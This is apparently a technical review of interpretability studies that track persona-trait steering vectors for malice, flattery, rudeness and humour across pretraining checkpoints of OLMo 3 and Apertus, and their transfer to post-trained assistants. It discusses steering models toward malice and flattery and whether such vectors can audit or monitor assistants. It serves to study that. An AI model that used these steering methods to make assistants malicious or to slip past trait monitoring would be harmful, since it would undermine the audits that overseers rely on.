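Because all the checkpoints share one list of strengths, a crosscoder could also make some features seem to form earlier than they do. For example, an early checkpoint might represent only insults, while a later one represents hostility in general. Insults and hostility often occur together, so a hostility feature could receive a nonzero vector at the early checkpoint, even though that checkpoint doesn't represent general hostility.

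### When simple and abstract features form

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints. Some features exist in the randomly initialized network and mostly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The previous public checkpoint is at step 512, so they could have started forming as early as around 1.1 billion tokens.

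Before that point, the models mainly learn how often words occur and which words follow which. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and both differences quickly fell to low values. During this period, the training loss also approached the lowest possible from those frequencies alone. A trait direction from this stage could hardly represent more than vocabulary. If OLMo 3 followed a similar schedule, its directions for malice and rudeness would have formed between about 1 and 12.6 billion tokens. This range is rough because the two model families differ in data, batch size and learning rate.

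Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, with their vectors before and after almost at right angles, and then turn more slowly. A vector from before the change would therefore steer the finished model poorly, even if a probe had worked at that checkpoint.

More complex features tend to peak later, but the relationship is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that connects varied contexts. The correlation between this rating and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. Peak time also doesn't show when a feature first forms, since an abstract feature could begin at step 1,000 and take the rest of training to reach full strength.

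The differences are clearer among features that Ge and colleagues identified by fixed rules. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, or 2 to 10 billion tokens. Induction features, which respond when a word appears for a second time and help the model repeat what followed it the first time, mostly form between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. Yet Olsson and colleagues dated the basic mechanism for this copying to about 2.5 billion tokens in other models. An ability may therefore begin long before most of its associated features form, so a single malice feature might not form at the same time as the model's ability to write malicious text.

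Bayazit and colleagues studied whether features affect what a model does. They used pairs of sentences that differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on these pairs rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion. They then estimated how much the preference for the correct verb would fall if they set a feature to zero. Each share in this table is a feature's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all three.

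| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The last column is the end of training, which others put at 300 billion tokens. The difference appears to come from rounding the batch size down to 2 million tokens.)

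Features that matter early tend to detect particular word fragments, and later ones detect grammatical classes. The shares don't measure effect size, so a feature with a tiny effect that appears only at the end would also have a share near 1. The effects are estimated from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues note that such estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it continued to change. OLMo 1 developed more slowly. Its accuracy improved at about 2 and 4 billion tokens and mostly levelled off after 33 billion, but more abstract features continued to appear until 3 trillion, including one for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills. So a model's pass rate for malicious text could stay constant while the way it represents malice changes.

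Features for students or jobs represent kinds of people rather than dispositions. Neither study looked for dispositions, but Bayazit and colleagues published their crosscoders, so other researchers could look for them. They could run malicious and kind passages through a crosscoder, find the features whose strengths differ most between the two, and track how those features' vectors grow across checkpoints. They would still need to steer the model with the vectors to learn whether the features affect the text it generates.

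Features may form at about the same point in training in larger models as in such small ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters tend to develop the tested abilities after the same number of training tokens. However, *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for semantic categories appear only once both model size and training time pass certain thresholds. A trait feature missing from a small model might therefore exist in a larger one.

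### What the frequency of facts can tell us about traits

Merullo and colleagues give thresholds for the two OLMo models and for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus as Pythia. In GPT-J, more than 90% of edits succeeded once the two halves of a fact had appeared together about 2,000 times on average. The model never formed a good linear map between stars and their constellations, which had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

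How often a fact's subject and object appear together correlates with successful edits at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appears and 0.59 for the object. The equivalent for hostility might be how often insults, threats and mockery occur in the same document, rather than how common insults are. This would also fit the argument that next-word prediction favours a general trait when its signs occur together. Researchers could measure both frequencies in the OLMo 3 data and see which better predicts when the hostility direction forms.

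The general idea may carry over from facts to traits, but I don't think the thresholds do. A fact has one correct answer, and an edit succeeds when the model produces the chosen word, whereas a trait slightly changes the probability of many words. The linear map for instruments also takes each musician to a different instrument, while a persona vector adds the same shift to every text. The study of facts is correlational, and common facts may be easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency.

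*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model made toxicity easier for a probe to detect. This is some experimental evidence that frequency matters for a property closer to a trait.

Merullo and colleagues fitted some of their linear maps to examples that the model answered incorrectly, and these maps worked as well as those fitted only to correct answers. This result supports extracting persona vectors from human-written passages at checkpoints that still generate poor text.

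### Phases in the geometry of activations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective number of directions a model's activations occupy. They computed it as exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of the variance along each principal direction. If the variance is evenly divided among four directions, the result is 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6.

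In both Pythia and OLMo 2, this number falls, rises and falls again. The first fall happens while the learning rate is increasing, when the activations collapse onto a few directions and the models write repetitive text. The number then grows two- to threefold as the models learn short phrases from the training data. During the second fall, the variance becomes more concentrated again, and the Pythia models get better at questions that depend on longer context. Later in OLMo 2's training, there are signs of another cycle.

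The early collapse helps explain why steering experiments fail at the first checkpoints. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that the average cosine similarity between representations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. When almost all activations point the same way, the model can write little except repetitions, so the persona-vector recipe has no usable continuations to work with. A trait direction could still exist, because subtracting one set's average activation from the other's removes whatever the two sets share.

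It is harder to tell from the later phases when traits form. Flattery depends on who is speaking to whom, so it might develop mostly in the final phase, along with the use of longer context, while rudeness could rely on shorter phrases. We can't tell these cases apart from the effective number of directions, because it would be the same whichever directions represented a trait.

Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models need to answer science questions. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model still got 89% right after they removed the ten directions with the most variance, almost the same as before. When they kept only those ten, it got 20%, which is no better than guessing. The model can therefore use directions with little variance, and a trait direction could be among them. Searching the highest-variance directions in ordinary text would then miss it, which is a reason to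 use contrasting texts.

### Variation between random seeds

Nearly all these dates come from one training run per model. In the PolyPythias runs, the sentiment probe's accuracy followed much the same course from seed to seed, so a single run is probably typical. But van der Wal and colleagues don't give an onset for each seed, so we can't say how much the date varies between seeds.

Models with similar scores can behave differently on particular examples. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that runs with different seeds gave to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. With four options chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The early peak may occur because all the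 runs rely on the same word frequencies at that stage. If traits behave similarly, a malice direction could form at about the same time in two runs, but steering with it could change different continuations in each.

In the same runs, a behavioural bias appears between steps 100 and 1,000. As the models begin to learn grammatical gender agreement, they suddenly develop a strong preference for male words. On a benchmark with more varied stereotypes, bias increases around the same point but less sharply. This suggests that some socially meaningful tendencies can come from word statistics alone, well before most crosscoder features form.

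Bias scores vary much more between seeds than accuracy does. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. An experiment on trait directions across seeds would have a similar problem, because the judge's scores are noisy even for a single model. Repeating the measurement several times within each run would show how much of the variation in onset comes from training and how much from the test.

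## Whether the directions stay the same through pretraining

The first persona vectors in OLMo 3 point in a noticeably different direction from the final ones, though the two are far more similar than unrelated directions would be. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the vector from each checkpoint with the vector for the same trait in the final base model. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73 degrees) at the earliest checkpoint that yielded a vector, and it rose steadily from there.

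This could mean that training refined one direction, replaced it with a partly similar one, or changed the model's internal coordinates while the trait stayed the same.

### How the vectors move

Neighbouring checkpoints gave similar vectors throughout the run, with the largest changes early on. The first and last vectors could still have a low similarity, because small changes can add up. Malice, flattery and rudeness each have 15 vectors, and so 14 steps between neighbours. If each vector had a cosine of 0.92 with the one before, and its new component were orthogonal to all the earlier vectors, the first and last would have a cosine of 0.92¹⁴, or about 0.31.

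The steady rise in similarity to the final vector is weak evidence of convergence, because any drifting vector becomes more similar to its endpoint as it approaches it. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is more informative. The vectors moved more between early checkpoints, even though the first interval covers only 8.4 billion tokens and the one from 2.97 to 5.93 trillion covers about 350 times as many. The directions therefore changed much more slowly later in training. However, some of this late stability may have nothing to do with traits, because developers usually lower the learning rate late in a run, which slows changes throughout the network.

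Features other than traits also change early in pretraining. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features across seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. Most appearances and disappearances happened in the first 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of all the vectors, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. The four traits are separate from the start, and each follows a coherent path to a cluster of late checkpoints. Flattery stays close to where it began. Malice and rudeness move in parallel, and the researchers suggest that the model's representations of them may be intertwined. In Apertus, the vectors drift less and their paths oscillate more, probably because the first public checkpoint comes much later.

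Sampling noise lowers cosine similarity too. If the true direction never changes but the early vector includes random error three times as long as the true difference, the early vector's cosine with the true direction is 1/√10, or 0.32. Two early vectors with separate errors of this size would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other. Neighbouring vectors are more similar than that, so noise can't be the main reason for the 0.3, although it may contribute.

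### What a cosine of 0.3 means

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists a width of 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. If OLMo 3 has the same width, 0.3 is about 19 times the spread of 0.016 for random vectors.

Random vectors are too easy a comparison, though, because activations don't fill the space evenly. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found that a single direction dominates the variance in the transformers they studied. If persona vectors effectively varied along only 100 directions, the spread would be 0.1, and 0.3 would be only three times as large.

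The vector for a different trait is a better baseline than a random vector. *SHIFT* (2026) gives an example from image generators, where the direction for nudity had an average cosine of 0.71 between two versions of a model, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. Even 0.25 would have looked like strong agreement against random vectors. For OLMo 3, the equivalent baseline would be the cosine between the first malice vector and the final vectors for rudeness, flattery and humour. The two-dimensional map shows these distances only roughly.

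*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the probe direction had a cosine of 0.72 between the base model and its post-trained versions. The persona study examined a different concept with a different method, but its cosine of 0.3 indicates a much larger change in direction.

With a cosine of 0.3, only 9% (0.3²) of the early vector's squared length lies along the final vector, but the two vectors could have more in common than this. Suppose each consists of a shared part with 30% of the squared length and an unrelated part with the other 70%. Their cosine is still 0.3, but each has a cosine of √0.3, or about 0.55, with the shared part, so a push of the same size along either vector moves the activation equally far along the shared part. If only the shared part affected the text,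 the early vector would steer the final model as well as the final vector does.

A vector can contain parts that help to recognize a trait but do little to produce it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best predicts a concept from the activations differs from the one that best changes the output. Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the parts that help to recognize a trait and the parts that help to produce it.

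### Rotated coordinates

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Take the two vectors from the start of the report, (4, 3, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0, 3, 4) at a late one. Suppose that between the two checkpoints training only swapped the first and third numbers in every activation and adjusted all the weights to match. The model would compute exactly what it did before, and malice would have the same relation to everything else, even though the cosine between the two vectors is 0.36.

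In a real network, this could happen less neatly, with every direction turning a little. Concepts seem to be only weakly tied to particular axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) matched the individual axes of separately trained models and got an average alignment score of 0.27, which fell only to 0.25 when one model's axes were rotated at random. Within a single run, each checkpoint starts from the previous one, so the axes can still drift, but only gradually.

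Researchers can separate drift of this kind from a change in the trait with a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment:

1. Run the same ordinary text through both checkpoints and record the activations at one layer, leaving out the persona prompts.
2. Find the rotation R that brings the early activations A as close as possible to the late activations B, by minimizing ‖AR − B‖. Reflections, such as the swap above, count as rotations here.
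3. Apply R to the early persona vector and compute its cosine with the late one again.

If the cosine rises from 0.3 to nearly 1 after the rotation, the coordinates changed but the trait kept its place among the other representations. The direction itself changed if the cosine stays near 0.3. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so fitting it would require a lot of text, and checking the fit would require separate text. Sawmya and colleagues used this kind of alignment to bring Pythia models of different sizes into one set of coordinates. Nobody seems to have applied it to persona vectors from different checkpoints.

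The closest measurement comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. McCann compared a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens) with the same model at the end of training. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint explained 91% of the variance in that checkpoint's activations. On the other checkpoint, it scored −0.86, worse than always predicting the average. A single rotation of the activations raised the score to 0.73. Much of the change between the two checkpoints was therefore a change of coordinates.

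The size of this rotation also indicates how much it would lower a cosine. McCann gives the distance between R and the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, as 16.81 in 512 dimensions. For any rotation, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

1 − ‖R − I‖² / 2d = 1 − 16.81² / 1,024 = 0.72.

A rotation like this would lower a typical direction's cosine from 1 to 0.72, well short of the fall to 0.3 in OLMo 3. This suggests that rotation explains only part of the low cosine. The comparison is loose, though, because the model is a hundredth the size of OLMo 3 and a trait direction could turn much more than the average direction.

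Other evidence points to more than rotation. Li and colleagues found that the way variance is divided among the principal directions changes in phases over pretraining, at all depths of the network. A rotation can't change this division, so the phases must involve some stretching or reorganization.

Measures that ignore rotation give mixed results about when a representation settles. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten other tokens with the most similar activations, and checked how many of these neighbours two models had in common. By step 5,000, or 10.5 billion tokens, a Pythia model shared about as many neighbours with a finished model of a different architecture as it ever would. The overall shape of its activations took much longer to settle. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared dictionaries fitted to checkpoints of three small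 Pythia models, and found that only the first two layers converged to their final state. Persona vectors come from the middle layers, where the representation was still changing at the end of training by this measure.

An alignment more flexible than a rotation can hide real changes. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues broke activations down into components and trained a map from an earlier checkpoint's components to the final one's. The map could stretch and shift as well as rotate. When they put the mapped activations into the final model, its token-prediction accuracy typically fell by only 2.7 percentage points. But the mapped activations were no closer to the real ones than the average activation was, so the predictions may not have depended much on the replaced activation. For persona vectors,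 a rotation is safer because it preserves the angles between traits.

Any alignment should also pass a causal test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation between models trained separately on different languages, then used it to move activations from one model into another during a factual task. The equivalent test for persona vectors is to steer the final model with the early vector and, separately, with a rotated copy of it. If coordinate drift is the problem, the rotated vector should work better.

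### A shared good-against-bad component

Even a high cosine after alignment wouldn't show that the early vector represents malice in particular. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 385 traits from a language model. Two principal components accounted for 59% of the variation among them, and the second separated warm, friendly traits from hostile and unhappy ones. Vectors for different bad traits are therefore likely to overlap a good deal.

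Suppose a model represents traits with three numbers. The first represents general badness, the second what is specific to malice, and the third what is specific to rudeness. The final vectors are (3, 4, 0) for malice and (3, 0, 4) for rudeness. If an early checkpoint distinguishes only good from bad, its malice vector might be (1, 0, 0). This vector has a cosine of 0.6 with both final vectors, and adding it to the final model would raise rudeness as much as malice.

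Malice and rudeness follow parallel paths on the OLMo 3 map, which would fit this account. The parallel paths would also fit a drift of the whole coordinate system, which would move both traits together. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by estimating the component shared by many bad traits, subtracting it from every vector and comparing what is left. A simpler test would be to steer the final model with the early malice vector and have the judge score the text for rudeness as well. The published results include only each vector's score on its own trait.

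### Steering the final base model with earlier vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from earlier pretraining checkpoints to the final base model without aligning them first, which tests whether the overlap affects the text the model generates. They report that the earlier vectors do steer the final OLMo 3 base model, but they plot only averages over three groups of checkpoints. The earliest group combines all checkpoints below 100 billion tokens, so the plot can't show whether the vector from 12.6 billion tokens, which has a cosine of about 0.3, steers the model by itself.

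The Apertus results are available for each checkpoint. The table averages the eight vectors from 0.21 to 2.1 trillion tokens and the seven from 2.9 to 15 trillion. For the early vectors, the push was equally strong in both tests.

| Trait | Early vectors, effect on their own checkpoint | Early vectors, effect on the final base model | Early vectors significant on the final base model | Later vectors, effect on the final base model |
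|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | +29.5 | +4.9 | 1 of 8 | +12.4 |
| Flattery | +13.8 | +16.6 | 8 of 8 | +17.0 |
| Rudeness | +33.7 | +12.4 | 5 of 8 | +19.7 |

All the later vectors had significant effects. Early flattery vectors worked about as well as later ones, early rudeness vectors worked less well, and early malice vectors had little effect. All eight malice effects were positive, but if the researchers measured the unsteered score only once, an unusually low value would have raised all eight.

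The drop for malice from +29.5 to +4.9 overstates how much the direction changed, because the final model is also harder to steer. At the same strength, the final model's own malice vector gave only +14.0, so the early vectors' +4.9 was about a third of that. Stronger steering might have produced clearer results, since in the other experiment, steering two and a half times as strong gave +32.0 at the last checkpoint.

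The five Apertus flattery vectors that had no significant effect on their own checkpoints all had a significant effect on the final base model. The vector from 210 billion tokens, for example, gave +8.5 on its own checkpoint and +16.1 on the final one. The earlier irregular results are therefore more likely to come from the receiving model, or from noise in measuring it, than from missing or useless vectors.

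The results may be quite noisy. The flattery vector from the last checkpoint gave +26.3 on the final base model but +11.6 on the checkpoint it came from, at the same layer and strength, even though the two models should be identical or nearly so. The averages in the table are more reliable than any single result, but differences of a few points between averages mean little.

Tests of transfer also need to measure the trait itself, because a misaligned vector can change a model's output a lot without producing the intended trait. McCann moved steering vectors for sentiment and two other contrasts between separately trained Pythia models, without rotating them. The vectors changed output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the model they came from. The persona study avoids this problem by having a judge score the trait, but it compares against random vectors only when a vector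 steers the checkpoint it came from.

### Changes in what counts as malice or flattery

The kind of malice or flattery in a model's text can change even if the overall score doesn't. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the prompted continuations they used to compute the vectors. The labels for malice were four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a blow to one's pride, harm in the name of a moral cause, and sadism, or harm for pleasure. The labels for flattery were three categories from the ELEPHANT benchmark: validating someone's emotions, avoiding a direct response to a problematic view, and accepting a false or doubtful premise.

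The overall profile was fairly stable. Wounded pride and moral causes were rare in malicious text at every checkpoint, as was emotional validation in flattering text. Two categories changed. Sadism grew early in OLMo 3's training and also grew in Apertus. Indirectness declined throughout OLMo 3's training but not in Apertus.

The researchers interpret these changes as refinement of the traits, but the change in sadism may have a simpler explanation in the prompts. One of the malicious descriptions says that Alex finds deep satisfaction in the pain he causes. A model that follows this description more closely will write more sadistic continuations, even if its general representation of malice hasn't changed. The check of the labels against human judgment also included only six examples of sadism, although the labels were correct for all six.

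Indirectness could have a similar explanation. A weak model that writes vague text will often fail to address a problematic view, so its text may look indirect because the model lacks skill. Apertus could already write fairly well at its first public checkpoint, which would explain why the decline didn't appear in that model. This explanation fits less well with the OLMo 3 run, where the decline continued throughout.

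A shift between categories of malice is unlikely to account for a cosine of 0.3. Suppose harm as a means and sadism had orthogonal directions of equal length, and the share of sadism in the malicious text rose from 10% to 40%. The malice vector would go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), and the cosine between these is 0.89. The cosine would fall to 0.3 only if the text changed almost entirely from one kind of malice to the other.

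### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Changing the prompt format changes the malice vector nearly as much as most of pretraining does. Besides the usual descriptions of Alex, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used dialogues that stop just before Alex speaks, and neutral situations that the model continues as a story. In the dialogues and stories, examples earlier in the prompt set the tone. For the final OLMo 3 base model, 72% of the pairs generated from descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues.

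The three malice vectors had cosines of 0.43 to 0.48 with one another. The judging can't explain these low values, because switching to the second judge barely changed the vectors. The table shows how much each vector raised malice in every format, with the effect on OLMo 3 listed first and the effect on Apertus second.

| Vector extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
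|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 / 25.9 | 21.5 / 14.5 | 6.7 / 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 / 12.7 | 18.8 / 18.6 | 3.7 / 5.3 |
| Stories | 7.7 / 23.0 | 25.5 / 11.1 | 5.8 / 21.3 |

In OLMo 3, the format of the test matters more than the source of the vector. With any of the three vectors, dialogues are easy to steer and stories are hard. In Apertus, the most effective vector for each test format is the one extracted from that format, so the differences between the vectors seem to have some effect there.

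Outside persona research, too, steering vectors can have similar effects despite low cosine similarity. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, trained several vectors to give a model the same piece of knowledge, each with a different random seed. The vectors had similar effects on the model, but their cosine similarities with each other were fairly low.

The similarity of 0.3 over time should be compared with roughly 0.45 as well as with 1, because two vectors for the same trait, extracted from the same checkpoint with different formats, can be more than 60 degrees apart. The checkpoint series holds the format constant, so format doesn't cause the drift. But training may change how the model handles descriptions of a character, which would change the vector's direction even if the model's representation of malice stayed the same. Researchers could check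 this by extracting vectors from all three formats at each checkpoint and tracking what they have in common.

### What "stabilizes early" can mean

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the direction as preserved while training continues to refine it. That description is reasonable if it means that the early vector already contains something the final model responds to, and that the direction rotates more slowly after the early part of training. For malice in Apertus, there is little evidence for even this weaker claim before about 2.9 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the run.

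A vector can steer a model even if it points mostly in a different direction from the final vector, so successful steering doesn't show that the direction is nearly finished. Monitoring requires a closer match. If a researcher used the first OLMo 3 malice vector to score texts in the final model, and the activations varied equally in all directions, its scores would have a correlation of only 0.3 with those from the final vector. Real activations vary unevenly, so the correlation could be higher or lower, but an early vector that steers well may still be poor at detecting the trait.

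## What post-training inherits from the base model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished OLMo 3 assistant with a vector from every base-model checkpoint that had yielded one. They conclude that persona directions form early in pretraining and "remain effective after post-training". Their results support this for flattery, but for malice and rudeness, only vectors from late in pretraining have much effect on the assistant. The malice vector from the final base model raises the assistant's malice score by 11.3 points out of 100, while the one from 12.6 billion tokens, the first that worked on its own checkpoint, raises it by 0.09.

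### Steering the finished OLMo 3 assistant

The table shows the steering effect on the assistant for selected checkpoints, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05. The last row gives the effect of vectors extracted from the assistant itself.

| Source of the vector | Malice | Flattery | Rudeness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.09* | +4.71* | +0.79 | no vector |
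| 21.0 billion | +0.75* | +6.37* | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| 41.9 billion | +0.86* | +3.21* | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| 415 billion | +2.07* | +7.18* | +1.22 | +0.19 |
| 1.25 trillion | +1.02* | +9.01* | +2.30 | +0.01 |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.79* | +11.09* | +6.31* | +1.31* |
| 5.93 trillion (end of pretraining) | +8.03* | +9.76* | +6.92* | +1.41* |
| 6.08 trillion (final base model) | +11.30* | +7.11* | +9.61* | +1.15* |
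| The assistant itself | +19.36* | +20.14* | +20.60* | +8.59* |

Flattery transfers from the start. The seven vectors from before 100 billion tokens raise the assistant's score by an average of 4.7 points, and the eight later ones raise it by 7.9. For malice, the first seven vectors average only 1.4 points, while the last three average 9.1. No rudeness vector has a significant effect before 2.97 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

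The vectors from the end of pretraining proper, before midtraining exposed the base model to assistant-like text, already steer the assistant towards malice, flattery and rudeness by 7 to 10 points. Midtraining therefore can't explain the transfer.

Even the final base vectors are much weaker than the assistant's own, with 58% of the effect for malice, 35% for flattery and 13% for humour. The two rudeness figures aren't comparable, because the researchers steered with the assistant's own vector at an earlier layer and with less force. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that, because the vectors transfer, safety audits of base models can stand in for audits of the assistants built from them. These percentages suggest more caution, since an auditor who relied on the base model's flattery vector would miss much of what can make the assistant flatter people.

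### Very small effects with very small p-values

All 15 malice vectors have a statistically significant effect on the assistant, including the one that adds only 0.09 points. An increase that small can be significant because the test measures how consistently the scores rise, not how far. For each of the 20 neutral prompts, the researchers compare the scores with and without steering. If the vector had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. When the scores change on m prompts and rise on all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2/2^m.

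The clearest example is the model after DPO, where the earliest malice vector has an effect of +0.01 with a p-value of 0.002. The test gives this p-value, 2/2¹⁰, if the scores for ten prompts changed and all ten rose. An average of 0.01 over 20 prompts is a total of 0.2 points, so each of the ten scores would have risen by about 0.02 on a scale of 100. Changes this small are possible because the judge's scores aren't whole numbers.

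A shift of 0.09 points can be significant only if the unsteered scores hardly vary, presumably because the assistant almost never writes anything malicious. A base model's scores vary much more. The malice vector from the 21-billion-token checkpoint raised that checkpoint's score by 8.7 points, nearly a hundred times as much, but the result was not significant.

If one of the 200 answers went from 0 to 90, the average would rise by 0.45, so an increase of 0.09 probably doesn't include even one plainly malicious answer. An increase of 11.3 corresponds to about one such answer in eight. The early malice vector therefore has a detectable effect on the assistant, but one too weak to steer it in practice.

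### Possible reasons for the weak transfer

The first vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base vectors, which should weaken their effect. The push on the assistant was 0.55 times the length of a typical activation, so its component along the final malice vector was only 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 times that length. If the assistant writes malicious text only when the push exceeds some threshold, this may be too small. Steering the assistant with the final base vector at 30% of its usual strength would test this. If that effect were also near zero, the first vector's low cosine similarity would be enough to explain its result.

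The base vectors come from continuations about a character called Alex, whereas the researchers tested the assistant in its own chat format. The prompt format alone changes a malice vector considerably, so some of the gap between base and assistant vectors may come from the format and not from post-training.

But neither reason explains why the same vectors work much better on the model after SFT. The seven earliest malice vectors raise that model's score by an average of 7.1 points, and five of them have significant effects. The average increase is 2.3 points after DPO and 1.4 after reinforcement learning. The vectors, format and steering strength are the same in all three tests. The early directions therefore contain something that a chat-trained model responds to, and later post-training removes most of that response.

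### Does DPO suppress the traits?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe post-training as adjusting how strongly a model expresses its traits, with most of the suppression occurring at the DPO stage. Their evidence comes from steering each post-trained model both with a vector extracted from that model and with vectors from the base model.

| Trait | Vector | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final assistant |
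|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | each model's own | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Malice | final base | +16.5 | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Flattery | each model's own | +16.2 | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Flattery | final base | +16.2 | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Rudeness | each model's own | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Rudeness | final base | +38.1 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humour | each model's own | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
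| Humour | final base | +5.3 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

With each model's own vectors, SFT raises the steering effects for malice and flattery, and DPO then lowers them. After DPO, malice is about as easy to steer as in the base model, and flattery is easier. The effect for rudeness rises between SFT and DPO. So these results don't show that DPO suppressed any of these traits below its level in the base model.

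The base vectors are better for comparing stages because the vector stays the same while the model changes. All 15 malice vectors and all 15 rudeness vectors had less effect after DPO than after SFT. But 13 of the 15 flattery vectors had slightly more effect after DPO. Their effect had dropped earlier, between the base model and SFT. DPO therefore seems to make OLMo 3 harder to push towards malice and rudeness but not towards flattery.

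The rudeness results also cast doubt on the claim that SFT suppresses rudeness. The SFT model's own vector has almost no effect, but the final base vector adds 20 points and the end-of-pretraining vector adds 36, so the model can evidently still be rude. Its own vector may be poor because a model trained on polite examples produces little rude text to extract it from. The settings may also matter, since the researchers applied the base vectors at layer 20 with c = 0.75 and the model's own vector at layer 16 with c = 0.5. Either explanation weakens the suggestion, based on the figure of 2.5, that dialogue training could have hidden an anger direction in Crystal.

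"Suppression" can also be a misleading description of these results, because the steering effect doesn't measure how malicious or flattering a model is without steering. A developer could make a model much kinder without changing how it responds to a malice vector.

### Apertus-Instruct

In Apertus, too, the rudeness and flattery vectors from later checkpoints affect the assistant much more than those from earlier ones. The table uses the same two groups of checkpoints as the earlier comparison on the final base model, from 0.21 to 2.1 trillion tokens and from 2.9 to 15 trillion.

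| Trait | Early vectors on the final base model | Later vectors on the final base model | Early vectors on the assistant | Later vectors on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +16.6 | +17.0 | +8.8 | +24.8 |
| Rudeness | +12.4 | +19.7 | +7.0 | about +29 |

Flattery vectors from early in pretraining steer the final base model as well as later ones do, but they have only about a third of the later vectors' effect on the assistant. A vector that transfers well within pretraining may therefore not transfer equally well to the assistant. Effect sizes shouldn't be compared between the two models, because the researchers steered the assistant much harder.

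For rudeness, the effect on the assistant rises from +8.7 to +29.4 between 2.1 and 2.9 trillion tokens. In OLMo 3, the first vector with a significant effect came from about the same point, 2.97 trillion tokens. The similar timing could easily be a coincidence, since there are only two models and their checkpoints are widely spaced.

Malice vectors barely transfer to Apertus-Instruct. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, but the largest effect, 9.2 points, comes from the vector at 420 billion tokens. The last two vectors, from 13.1 and 15 trillion tokens, add only 4.8 and 4.5 points. However, the researchers used a steering strength of c = 0.6 for the first six vectors and 0.3 for the last seven, so the later vectors might do much better at 0.6.

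### Building the Assistant Axis

Malice and flattery are at most parts of a character, and developers train assistants to avoid both. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's own character in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method resembles the one used to find persona vectors, but with characters instead of traits.

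1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. The questions invite different answers from different characters, such as how you view people who take credit for others' work.
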